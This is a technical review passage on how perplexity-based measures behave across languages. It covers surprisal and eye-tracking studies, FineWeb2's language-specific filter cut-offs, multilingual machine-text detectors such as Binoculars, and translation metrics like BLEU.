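*Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest support for surprisal theory. The data came from MECO, a collection of eye movements from people reading encyclopaedia-style articles on the same topics in their native languages. The languages included English, Russian, Korean, Turkish, Hebrew and Finnish. Adding surprisals from the multilingual model mGPT significantly improved the fit for gaze duration in all 11 languages.

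The effect was also similar in size. Each extra bit of surprisal, or halving of the word's probability, added 2 to 4 milliseconds of reading time in every language. Readers would therefore spend 8 to 16 milliseconds longer on a word with a probability of 1/64 than on one with a probability of 1/4. That difference is small compared with the average gaze duration of 227 milliseconds in the 2021 study's English data.

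The same team found a weak correlation of −0.19, which was not significant, between mGPT's perplexity in a language and its gain in fit to reading times in that language. This is poor evidence either way, because tokenization affects comparisons of perplexity between languages.

Wilcox, Meister and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training 104 small and medium-sized models, eight for each of 13 languages, and comparing them only within a language. When the regression included both a word's surprisal and the surprisal a reader could expect before seeing it, models with lower average surprisal fitted reading times better in 11 languages. With the word's surprisal alone, as in the 2021 study, they fitted better in ten. Of the other three languages, Finnish and Korean showed no significant relation, and in German the models with lower average surprisal fitted significantly worse.

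MECO has no Japanese data, so this study could not check the original exception. The researchers suggested that Japanese might differ because it mixes characters for syllables with characters for whole words. The German result suggests that script is not the only possible cause. However, with eight models per language and 13 languages, a single reversal could be due to chance.

The reversal for large models also appears outside English, but it depends on the measure. De Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Scaling in Cognitive Modelling*, scored MECO texts in ten languages with four versions of the multilingual model XGLM. On average, the smallest version (564 million parameters) best predicted first fixations, and the second smallest (1.7 billion) best predicted total reading time. The largest (4.5 billion) was not the best on any of the three measures.

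### Mandarin: three sets of texts, different answers

Mandarin once looked like an exception to surprisal theory. Xu, Chon and colleagues (2023), in *The Linearity of the Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times across Languages*, found that surprisal did not improve predictions of Mandarin reading times. However, their Mandarin dataset was small, and neither of their language models was trained mainly on Chinese.

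Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, returned to the question with five models that they trained only on Chinese text. Their eye movements came from people reading a detective novel, news reports and the Mandarin part of MECO, with more than 570,000 total reading times in all. Surprisal improved the fit for every model, text collection and measure. Whether larger models did better depended on what people were reading, as the gains for total reading time show:

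| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

(The gains grow with the amount of data, so only figures in the same row are comparable.)

The largest model did best on the novel, but on the encyclopaedia-style articles its gain was less than a third of the smallest model's. A researcher who used only the novel would have concluded that Mandarin follows the early English pattern, while one who used only the articles would have concluded that it follows the Japanese pattern. The 2021 contrast between English and Japanese was based on one text collection per language, so it may be due as much to the texts as to the languages.

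Zhu and colleagues could not explain the difference. Michaelov and Levy's proposal is consistent with the results for the news reports and the articles, where the models' fit declined as their surprisals moved away from simple word statistics. On the novel, the largest model's surprisals moved as far from those statistics as on the news reports, but its fit for total reading time fell by only 3% from its peak, compared with 24% on the news reports. The novel was the only narrative, so the researchers could not separate the effect of genre from the effects of the novel's other features.

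In tests on five languages, *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) found that representations in a model's early layers predicted first fixations and gaze durations better than surprisal did, while surprisal was better for total reading time. The best predictor also varied by language.

### Reading ease and fluency

The evidence that people slow down at improbable words gives perplexity a modest connection to reading ease in many languages, but it does not justify using one perplexity cut-off for all of them. An effect of 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit describes how reading time differs between words in the same language. Each language's regression also has its own intercept, so a Finnish text and an English text with the same perplexity need not be equally easy to read.

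Even within a language, a text's overall perplexity can be a poor guide to how fast people read it. In the Mandarin data, people read the encyclopaedia-style articles slowest, though these had the lowest perplexity (31.5), and the novel fastest, though it had the highest (60.9). A filter that rejected text with a perplexity above 40 would have kept only the articles. Perplexity was not the only difference, because different people read the two and the readers of the articles had to answer comprehension questions. But a developer who filters text by perplexity does not control for differences in subject and genre either.

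A developer who wants a score that reflects readers' effort also cannot simply choose the model with the lowest perplexity. Chat models may be an even worse choice. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin found in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* that instruction-tuned models were often worse at simulating human reading than the base models they came from.

A model that predicts reading times poorly may still distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For example, a large model that gives "Presley" a higher probability than readers do will underestimate their reading time, but it has made no mistake about English. Readers also slow down at a rare surname in a fluent sentence. Reading ease is only one part of fluency, and these studies used stories, news and articles that people had written or translated with care. They show that surprisal helps predict where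 readers slow down in good text, but they did not test whether it distinguishes good text from bad.

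## Web-text filters: replacing English cut-offs in FineWeb2

Language models learn mostly from web pages, many of which contain little real writing. Some are menus or lists of keywords, and others repeat one advert dozens of times. Before training, developers therefore run a filter, a program that discards any page that breaks one of a set of simple rules. Most of the rules use statistics, such as average word length, that a computer can calculate for billions of pages. Each rule has a cut-off, and researchers chose most of the cut-offs for English.

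In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of replacing the English cut-offs. FineWeb2 is a collection of about 5 billion web pages in more than 1,000 languages, published by the AI company Hugging Face with researchers from the Swiss university EPFL.

The evidence on fluency is indirect because these filters screen web pages, not text that models write, and the researchers did not measure how fluent the remaining pages were. They trained models on the pages each filter kept and tested the models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. A filter can raise those scores by removing ungrammatical text, but also by removing adverts or pages in the wrong language.

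### Rules that depend on the language

The rules come from two English projects. DeepMind wrote the Gopher rules for the training data of its 2021 language model Gopher, and Hugging Face added more in 2024 for FineWeb, the English predecessor of FineWeb2.

| Rule group | What the rules check |
|---|---|
| Gopher Quality | average word length, words without letters, common function words, page length |
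| Gopher Repetition | repeated lines and repeated phrases of 2 to 10 words |
| FineWeb Quality | lines that end without punctuation, number of lines relative to words |

Word length shows the problem most clearly. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, while German joins words into long compounds. A filter that requires an average of at least three characters per word would keep almost any English page but reject nearly every Chinese page. Even counting words is hard in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which are written without spaces between words, so FineWeb2 uses word-splitting programs made for particular languages. If a language has no such program, FineWeb2 uses one made for a related language, such as Italian for Sicilian.

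Counts of repeated phrases depend on grammar. "In the house" and "from the house" share two words, but their Finnish equivalents, *talossa* and *talosta*, share none. The punctuation rule relies on writers marking the end of each sentence, but Thai writers do not conventionally use a full stop to do this. *Mangosteen* (2025), a Thai dataset, drops the rule for that reason.

The Gopher rules also require at least two occurrences of very common words. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) lists the English ones as "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". A page without them is probably a table, gibberish or not in English. The number of such words varies by language. German, for example, uses *der*, *die* and *das* where English uses "the". Penedo and colleagues therefore built each language's list from every word above a set frequency in its Wikipedia.

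This went wrong for Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers. The language identifier had labelled two terabytes of text as Dagbani, but most of it was English and German, and the function-word rule removed very little of it. The Dagbani list included English words because many articles in smaller Wikipedias are untranslated copies from the English one. After the researchers cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the rule removed more than 99% of the pages.

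FineWeb2 kept some English cut-offs for every language, including a minimum page length of 50 words. That minimum is stricter for Finnish, which needs fewer words than English for the same content. Mangosteen raised the minimum for Thai to 200 words.

### Five ways to set a cut-off

Penedo and colleagues compared five methods for the rules they did adapt. An invented example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a rule rejects pages whose words average more than 7 letters. Across English pages, average word length has a mean of 5 letters, a median of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rule rejects 4% of the pages. In language B, the mean is 7, the median 7.2 and the standard deviation 1.5.

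| Method | How it sets the cut-off for B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | keeps the English value | 7 |
| MeanStd | goes as many standard deviations from the mean as in English, here two | 7 + 2 × 1.5 = 10 |
| Quantile | rejects the same share as in English, here 4% | 9.5, if 4% of B's pages are above 9.5 |
| 10Tail | rejects the most extreme 10% | 9, if 10% of B's pages are above 9 |
| MedianRatio | multiplies the English value by the ratio of the medians | 7 × 7.2 / 4.8 = 10.5 |

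The English cut-off would reject more than half of the pages in B. The other methods give cut-offs ranging from 9 to 10.5 because each keeps a different quantity constant across the languages. MeanStd uses the same arithmetic as the z-score correction some researchers apply to translation metrics.

Every method except the first needs a sample of text in the new language. The researchers tried both Wikipedia and Common Crawl, the public web archive that FineWeb2 is drawn from. A 10Tail cut-off calculated from Wikipedia rejects a tenth of Wikipedia articles but can reject far more of the web, where a larger share of pages is junk.

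*propella-1* (2026), which labels web documents for quality and other properties, gives a reason to doubt Quantile's assumption that quality is equal in every language. Its labels for FineWeb2 differed substantially between German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish, most of all for commercial bias and information density. The paper attributes these differences to the web in each language rather than to the filters, and recommends separate cut-offs for each language. However, the automatic labels may themselves be biased between languages.

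### How the English values ranked

Penedo and colleagues compared 23 versions of the filters, including an unfiltered version for each rule group, in Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. They trained one model per version and language, 207 in all, each with 1.46 billion parameters and 29 billion tokens of training text in that language. They ranked the versions within each language by benchmark score, then averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better.

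| Rule group | Versions | No filter | English values | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb Quality | 8 | 7.00 | not trained | 10Tail on Wikipedia, 3.00 |
| Gopher Quality | 8 | 6.33 | not trained | Quantile on Wikipedia, 3.22 |
| Gopher Repetition | 7 | 6.22 | 4.22 | MeanStd on Common Crawl, 2.22 |

The researchers did not train models with the English values for FineWeb Quality or Gopher Quality, because they skipped any combination in which a single rule would remove more than 75% of the text in at least one language or the rules would remove nothing. Either result makes a cut-off useless, so the English values for word length and punctuation failed before any training.

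The English repetition cut-offs did better than no filter but had the worst average rank of the six filtered versions, slightly behind Quantile (4.11 on Common Crawl and 4.00 on Wikipedia). Averaged over the nine languages, they removed 26.4% of the text, while MeanStd, which ranked best, removed 25.6%. Since these totals are close, MeanStd must have done better by removing different pages or by spreading the removals differently between languages, rather than by being more lenient overall. The published averages do not show which of the two it was.

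These ranks are stronger evidence that filtering helps than that any one method is best. If all versions in a group were equally good, chance would typically move an average rank over nine languages about 0.7 places from the middle. The unfiltered versions ranked 1.8 to 2.5 places worse than the middle. The winners ranked 1.3 to 1.8 places better, but part of that lead is luck, because each was picked as the best of seven or eight versions.

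In longer runs of 350 billion tokens, the researchers applied the chosen filters to deduplicated text. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, scores rose in all six languages with detailed results, by between 0.9 points (Thai) and 3.9 points (French). These runs compared filtered with unfiltered text, so they do not show how much better the adapted cut-offs were than the English ones.

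Filtering did, however, lower scores on the two Thai and two Turkish tests in which models had to write an answer instead of choosing one. On the Turkish history test THQuAD, the score fell from 25.6 to 20.6. These tests are noisy, and they measure word overlap with a reference answer, not fluency. Still, they come closest to testing what the models write, and they provide no evidence that filtering improved the models' writing in Thai or Turkish.

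### Language-identification confidence

Before applying these rules, a developer has to sort pages by language. FineWeb2 does this with GlotLID, a program that guesses a page's language and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Low confidence can mean that the page is noisy or that the language has a close relative.

Earlier datasets used one cut-off for all languages, 0.5 in CC-100 and 0.7 in mC4. Penedo and colleagues instead calculated one from the confidence scores of all pages labelled with a language:

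cut-off = median − standard deviation, raised to 0.3 if lower and reduced to 0.9 if higher

With a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the cut-off would be 0.80. To check the formula, the researchers trained models on text filtered at different cut-offs and noted which range gave the best scores. Their data also show how unevenly a single cut-off of 0.7 would work with GlotLID:

| Language | Text removed at 0.7 | Best range | Formula |
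|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | at most 2.5% | 0.80 or higher | 0.90 |
| Thai | at most 2.7% | 0.90–0.96 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 3% | 0.88–0.90 | 0.88 |
| Turkish | about 5% | 0.87 or higher | 0.88 |
| French | 5–10% | 0.75–0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 15–20% | 0.90–0.94 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | 20–25% | 0.48–0.56 | 0.68 |
| Telugu | about 25% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Swahili | more than 70% | 0.19–0.54 | 0.30 |

Arabic and Russian can have strict cut-offs because GlotLID gives most of their pages high confidence scores. A cut-off of 0.88 removes only about 5% of the Arabic text. In Swahili, even a cut-off of 0.3 removes 64%, because half of the pages labelled Swahili score below about 0.19. With a median that low, the formula's lower limit sets the Swahili cut-off. Removing so much text still raised the benchmark score, from 8.8 with no cut-off to 10.9.

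The formula missed the best range in Chinese and Hindi, though this may matter little, since the best range in Hindi scored only 0.1 points higher than no cut-off. Scores also varied for no obvious reason. For example, when the Turkish cut-off rose from 0.704 to 0.724, it removed another 1.1% of the text and the score fell by one point. With only one model per cut-off, the edges of these ranges are uncertain.

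For rare languages, high confidence from GlotLID may mainly mean that a page resembles the Bible. *CommonLID* (2026), a test of language identifiers on web text, notes that the Bible is GlotLID's only training text for most of these languages. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script combinations, more than half of the pages come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model trained on these pages would learn a translated and often formal style that may be grammatical but unnatural.

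Confidence also fails to separate some languages from larger related languages. Penedo and colleagues asked native speakers to check 2,000 pages for each of three lower-resource languages. Only 1.75% of the pages labelled Moroccan Arabic were in that language, compared with 2.1% for Gilaki, a language of Iran, and 69% for Bavarian. They then kept only pages that contained a word typical of the language and rare in others, or whose web address suggested that language. This raised the share to 27% for Gilaki and 95% for Bavarian, but only to 4% for Moroccan Arabic.

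### Against hand-tuned datasets

Models trained on FineWeb2 did better than models trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages. Five of the 14 are a fairer test because they were not used to design the filters. Among these, FineWeb2 led in Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese. It was nearly tied with HPLT2, another multilingual dataset, in German (17.0 against 17.1) and clearly behind it in Indonesian (20.3 against 22.4). The datasets also differ in their sources and in how they remove duplicates, so the cut-offs alone cannot explain these results.

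In some languages, Penedo and colleagues found that a dataset made for that language alone still produced a better model. Native speakers often design such datasets, and they can change the rules themselves, as Mangosteen's developers did in Thai. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a project on Turkish legal text, adds a rule with no English equivalent. It measures how varied a page's suffixes are:

suffix entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

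Here each p is one suffix's share of all the suffixes on the page. If four suffixes are equally common, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If one suffix makes up 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. The project also accepts pages with a GlotLID confidence of 0.40, less than half of FineWeb2's Turkish cut-off.

For *MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages, developers adjusted the filters according to how much text they removed in each language, a manual version of Quantile. *DCAD-2000* (2025) replaces hand-set cut-offs with a program that looks for anomalous pages. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) keeps FineWeb2's rules but adds trained classifiers that pick out the best pages. Models trained on this selection matched the baseline with as little as 15% of the tokens, which suggests that many pages that pass FineWeb2's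 rules add little.

The value of such a filter may also depend on model size. In English, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that large enough models, trained for long enough, did better on unfiltered text. FineWeb2's cut-offs were the best for small models and short training runs, and nobody has shown that they are also best for large models in Thai or Swahili.

### Tests in Portuguese and Slovak

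In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) applied FineWeb2's Portuguese cut-offs to Arquivo.pt, an archive of the Portuguese web. To check the rules, they measured how well four language models predicted the discarded pages, in bits per byte. Pages that failed the Gopher Quality or FineWeb Quality rules were harder to predict than pages that passed. Pages that failed the repetition rules were the easiest to predict, because repeated phrases are easier to predict than new ones. A filter based on perplexity alone would therefore favour these repetitive pages.

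All four models, including one trained only on English, produced the same order. The result is better evidence for the rules than for the cut-offs, because the researchers sampled the pages that broke each rule most severely. To test a cut-off, they would have needed pages just above and just below it.

They also found that the rules often rejected good writing because of the clutter around it. When they deleted very short lines and repeated lines before filtering, in a trial on one part of the archive, 19% more pages passed. The final collection was still not all European Portuguese. Two classifiers labelled 14% and 17% of it as Brazilian, so some of it may be fluent but unnatural to a reader in Lisbon.

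In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026), an AI agent searched the 26.5 million Slovak pages in FineWeb2 for systematic faults. It found a content farm, a network of sites filled with machine-generated text, that made up 5.3% of the pages and 12.3% of the words. Stricter cut-offs would make this problem worse. A native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled farm pages to be defective, compared with 2 of 25 pages drawn at random from the whole collection.

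The farm's average language confidence was 0.98, far above the Slovak cut-off of 0.667, and its pages had almost no duplicates. Šuppa and colleagues then tried stricter conditions: a confidence of at least 0.9, no more than two copies of a page, and agreement from three other language identifiers. These would keep 86.6% of the farm but only 52.0% of the other pages, raising the farm's share of the collection from 5.3% to about 8.6%. A fluency score might also miss the farm, since the annotator had instructions to count even a fluent page as junk if it existed only to place links or keywords.

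## Detectors of machine-written text used outside English

The Slovak content farm that passed FineWeb2's filters consisted of machine-generated text. Teachers use programs to detect such text in essays, moderators in social media posts and developers in training data. Some detectors are classifiers that learn from examples of human and machine writing. Others use perplexity, which also serves as a fluency measure. A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its text usually has low perplexity, while people make less predictable choices. These detectors therefore flag a text as machine-written when its perplexity is too low, whereas a web filter might reject a page whose perplexity is too high.

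A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as machine-written, and its false-negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it misses. A university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag 100 of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one at a rate of 0.01%.

GPT-2 gives Russian text a much lower perplexity than English text, so a detector that used GPT-2 with a cut-off calibrated on English could flag even professional Russian translations as machine-written.

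### The Binoculars score

Low perplexity is an unreliable sign of machine writing even in English. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer combines words that rarely occur together, because the prompt asked for them. A detector that measures the answer's perplexity without the prompt may therefore classify it as human-written.

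Their detector, Binoculars, therefore compares how surprising a text is with how surprising a model would expect it to be. It uses two related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. The calculation has three steps:

1. At each position in the text, take the Instruct model's surprise at the token that actually comes next. The average is the logarithm of the perplexity.
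2. At each position, also work out how surprised the Instruct model would be, on average, if Falcon-7B had chosen the token. The average over the text is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity.
3. Divide the first average by the second.

Binoculars score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

Suppose only three words can follow "The cat". Falcon-7B gives "sat" a probability of 0.5, "slept" 0.4 and "sang" 0.1, while the Instruct model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under the Instruct model, the words have surprises of 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, so the expected surprise is 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.97. The ratio of actual to expected surprise is 2.4 if the text continues with "sang" and 0.53 if it continues with "sat", the latter being typical of machine-written text.

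Human writing averages about 1 over whole texts, and machine writing scores lower. The capybara text had a log perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human writing, but its expected surprise was even higher, so it scored only 0.73.

The Binoculars score is a ratio of two averages over the same number of tokens, so the token count cancels out. Splitting Russian into small pieces therefore does not lower the score in the way it lowers perplexity. The score still depends on how well the two models predict text in the language.

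Hans and colleagues set the Binoculars cut-off at 0.901 using only English texts. They combined news, stories, student essays and medical abstracts with equal numbers of texts by ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-13B and Falcon-7B, and chose the value that classified the most texts correctly. With a stricter cut-off that allowed a false-positive rate of 0.01%, Binoculars still detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's English texts.

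### Machine text that passes as human

Hans and colleagues also tried Binoculars on ChatGPT's writing in Arabic, Bulgarian, Russian and Urdu. It flagged few human texts but missed much of the machine text in all four languages. They considered missing machine text less harmful than flagging human text, and attributed the misses to Falcon, which writes these languages poorly. A model that is weak in Bulgarian cannot identify the wording that is typical of another model, so it may predict machine text about as poorly as human text.

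La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, measured the problem in 18 languages. They used about 300 human news articles per language and a similar number that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same headlines. They compared Binoculars with Fast-DetectGPT, which also works from a model's probabilities, and with their own detector, Luminol-AIDetect. These are the shares of machine-written articles that each detector missed in 12 of the languages:

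| Language | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Luminol-AIDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Spanish | 24.3% | 28.3% | 0.7% |
| Portuguese | 43.7% | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 50.8% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| German | 75.7% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| Dutch | 93.3% | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| Romanian | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| Polish | 98.0% | 69.3% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 100% | 88.7% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 100% | 68.3% | 21.3% |
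| Russian | 100% | 38.3% | 0% |
| Slovenian | 100% | 81.3% | 51.3% |
| Average of all 18 | 82.3% | 58.0% | 8.7% |

Binoculars wrongly flagged at most 1.3% of the human articles in any language. But in seven languages, including Arabic and Russian, it labelled every article as human, so the lack of false positives there isn't evidence that it can distinguish human from machine-written text.

La Cava and Tagarelli blame tokenizers that break up non-Latin scripts and words with many accents, making the probabilities less stable. That may contribute, but Binoculars also missed 93% of the machine-written articles in Dutch, which uses the Latin alphabet and few accents. Falcon's weakness in other languages explains the Dutch result better.

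### Comparing a text with its shuffled version

Luminol-AIDetect measures each text's perplexity twice with a single model, GPT-Neo, first as written and then with its sentences (or its words, if there is only one sentence) in random order. In La Cava and Tagarelli's English data, shuffling typically raised the perplexity of machine text to four or five times its original value, and that of human text to only 1.2 to 1.6 times. They suggest that machine text is more uniform from sentence to sentence, so shuffling disrupts it more.

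The detector computes several numbers from the two perplexities, such as their ratio, difference and sum. For each number, La Cava and Tagarelli fitted one probability curve to human texts and another to texts by GPT-3, using only English news. The detector labels a new text as human or machine-written depending on which curves better fit most of its numbers.

These English curves worked well in most of the other languages. One reason may be that each text is compared with a shuffled version of itself. A tokenizer that makes Russian look too predictable does so both before and after the shuffle, so the effect partly cancels out in the ratio, though not in the sum or the difference.

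The average miss rate of 8.7% is still too favourable. La Cava and Tagarelli tried many combinations of settings on the same 18 languages and chose one to minimise false positives and another to minimise misses. Luminol-AIDetect's near-zero false-positive rate comes from the first and the 8.7% from the second. Any detector can eliminate one kind of error by giving every text the same label, so a fair test needs both rates from one setting. With only 300 human articles per language, even zero false positives would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

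Replacing the scoring model, GPT-Neo, with the older and more English-centred GPT-2 raised the average false-positive rate across the languages to 6.1%. With Binoculars, a weaker scoring model instead led to more missed machine-written text.

### Detectors that flagged every text

An earlier test produced the opposite error on a larger scale. For *MULTITuDE*, Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023) collected news articles in 11 languages and had eight models write articles from the same headlines. Three statistical detectors, Rank, Entropy and DetectGPT, labelled every text as machine-written, so their false-positive rate was 100%. La Cava and Tagarelli later used an expanded version of this dataset.

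The detectors failed in English too, and the language model behind them, mGPT, is multilingual, so the failure is little evidence about how well their scores work in other languages. A more likely cause is the cut-off the software set. Macko and colleagues used a standard classifier with default settings, which labels a text as machine-written when it calculates a probability of at least 50%. Their dataset had about eight machine texts for every human one. If they trained the classifier on data in that proportion, it would label a text as human only if the text's score was more than eight times as likely among human texts as among machine texts. When the two groups' scores overlap heavily, no text may meet that condition.

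The three detectors wrongly flagged every human author but still had an accuracy of 89%, because 89% of the test texts were machine-written. GPTZero, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged only 2% of the human texts but missed 94% of the machine-written ones, for an accuracy of 16%. ZeroGPT, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged 17% of the human texts and missed 57% of the machine-written ones.

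### Is the score or the cut-off at fault?

When a detector fails in a new language, its scores may no longer separate human from machine text, or the cut-off may be in the wrong place. Error rates at a single cut-off cannot distinguish between these causes. A measure called AUROC can, because it does not depend on a cut-off. For Binoculars, it is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores lower than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off.)

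Nguyen and Akilesh (2025), in *VietBinoculars*, changed both the models and the cut-off for Vietnamese. They replaced Falcon, which they describe as trained mainly on English and French, with two existing Vietnamese models, PhoGPT-4B and its chat version. On news and fiction not used to set the cut-off, AUROC rose from about 0.76 to above 0.99.

The new cut-off cannot have caused that gain, and a new cut-off alone would not have made the original version accurate. If human and machine scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the best cut-off classifies only about 69% of a balanced set correctly at an AUROC of 0.76, compared with about 95% at 0.99.

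With the better models, the cut-off determined which errors remained. Nguyen and Akilesh calculated several cut-offs from 82,690 Vietnamese news texts, then checked them on another 38,258. A cut-off of 0.86 caught 95% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. Lowering it to 0.70 reduced the false-positive rate to 0.06%, but caught only 48% of the machine texts.

Most of these machine texts were continuations of news articles by two fairly small models, so they may have been easy to detect. When the researchers put the capybara question to 21 models in Vietnamese, a cut-off of 0.87 caught 17 of the answers, compared with nine at 0.70.

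### Changing only the cut-off

In *DETECTRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the complementary test, keeping the models the same and changing only the cut-off. They ran Binoculars with two versions of the multilingual model Qwen2.5-7B on six kinds of text in eight languages. The machine texts came from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. They set a cut-off on each language's training texts and applied each one to test texts in all eight languages.

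Their measure, macro-averaged F1, combines both kinds of error into a score out of 100. On this balanced data, guessing at random would score about 50, and giving every text the same label would score 33.

| Test language | English cut-off | Own cut-off | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.9 | 66.9 | – |
| Chinese | 60.5 | 72.4 | 12.0 |
| Portuguese | 75.0 | 81.0 | 6.1 |
| Russian | 74.1 | 79.9 | 5.8 |
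| Spanish | 70.2 | 75.4 | 5.1 |
| French | 78.1 | 81.5 | 3.4 |
| Arabic | 80.4 | 80.5 | 0.1 |
| German | 82.5 | 82.5 | 0 |

The gains, which come entirely from moving the cut-off, are large in Chinese, moderate in four languages and almost zero in Arabic and German. The cut-off set on Arabic scored only 52.3 on Chinese and 59.0 on Spanish, so English is not the worst source for a cut-off. Most of the remaining shortfall, at least 17 points in every language, comes from overlap between human and machine scores, which a new cut-off cannot remove.

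With Qwen as the scoring model, English had the lowest score of the eight languages, even with its own cut-off. The texts were also harder than those in earlier tests, because each model wrote from a one-sentence summary instead of continuing an article. Text from newer generators may also be harder to detect. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars missed 58% of 129 English texts written by a March 2024 version of GPT-4. None of these tests includes models from late 2026.

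Detectors perform worse when false positives must be rare. On all eight languages combined, a cut-off targeting a 1% false-positive rate lowered the F1 score from 75.9 to 59.8. On balanced data, that corresponds to catching only about 30% of the machine-written texts.

Wu and colleagues do not report AUROC, but their averages allow a rough estimate for a simpler detector that uses only average surprise per token. In English, human texts averaged 2.48 and machine texts 2.11. In Chinese, the averages were 2.47 and 2.26, and the scores varied more. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC is about 0.75 in English and 0.62 in Chinese. The English cut-off is close to right for Chinese because the average scores are similar, but the score separates human from machine texts less well in Chinese.

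Classifiers that learn from labelled examples did much better than Binoculars. One of them, mDeBERTa, scored at least 97 in every other language after training only on English texts. But in Macko and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained on English averaged 93 in English and 69 in other languages. Training on Spanish instead gave better results, even in German and Dutch.

### Non-native writers of English

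Detectors can also be unfair to people who write in English as a second language. These writers may use more common words and simpler sentences, which are easier for a model to predict. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested commercial detectors on essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English test. According to Hans and colleagues, the detectors wrongly flagged 48–76% of the essays as machine-written.

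Hans and colleagues replied with a test of Binoculars on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners of English ask for help with academic writing. Binoculars correctly labelled 99.67% of the essays as human. The result was the same for versions with corrected grammar, and the scores for the original and corrected essays largely overlapped.

An error rate of about 1 in 300 is far below the rates for TOEFL essays, possibly because of how the score is designed. If simple wording makes the next word easier to predict, it lowers both the expected and the actual surprise, so their ratio may hardly change. But the two studies used different essays as well as different detectors, so the essays may partly explain the lower error rate. The comparison with corrected versions also tests only the effect of grammatical mistakes, since a corrected essay can keep a learner's limited vocabulary, and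 the test had no matching essays by native speakers.

Neither study covers writers who use AI to improve their own text. Wu and colleagues had Qwen-Max polish human texts in all eight languages without changing their meaning or length. Human texts in their study averaged 2.24 in surprise per token, while machine-written and polished texts both averaged 1.83. A detector based on predictability alone would therefore have trouble distinguishing a student's essay polished by AI from one written by AI.

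## Translation metrics: equal errors, unequal scores

A translation metric can use the original text and, in most cases, a human reference translation, while a perplexity filter or a detector usually has only the text itself. Researchers designed translation metrics to judge both the accuracy and the fluency of a translation, but some developers now use them as fluency scores. Developers also average the scores over many languages, which makes sense only if equally good translations score the same in each.

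The most direct test of this is *XQ-MEval*, a set of translations from English into nine languages in which each translation has a known number of errors. On the metric COMET, Sinhala translations with four serious errors scored higher on average than French translations with two.

### From word overlap to trained metrics

BLEU measures how much of a translation's wording also appears in the reference:

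BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's single words that appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. The penalty lowers the score of translations that are too short. Another metric, chrF, compares sequences of up to six characters instead of words.

Inflection affects BLEU in the same way as it affects FineWeb2's counts of repeated phrases. If the reference is "in our houses" and the translation is "in your houses", two of the three English words match, but the Turkish equivalents, *evlerimizde* and *evlerinizde*, are single words that do not match. They differ by only one letter, so chrF would still find a large overlap.

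Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, showed how misleading this can be. They trained 40 systems to translate between English and 20 other European languages, using the same parliamentary speeches for every language. BLEU averaged 43.5 for translation into English and 38.7 for translation out of it, which seems to mean that the systems translated better into English. The researchers then measured how much the original sentence helped each system predict the translation:

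information transferred = bits needed without the original − bits needed with it

Measured in bits per sentence, the score was 98.0 (158.6 − 60.6) from English to Finnish and 92.1 from Finnish to English. The BLEU scores were in the opposite order, at 30.5 into Finnish and 38.2 into English. However, the score in bits requires the probabilities of the system that made the translation, so it cannot replace BLEU for scoring a finished translation of unknown origin.

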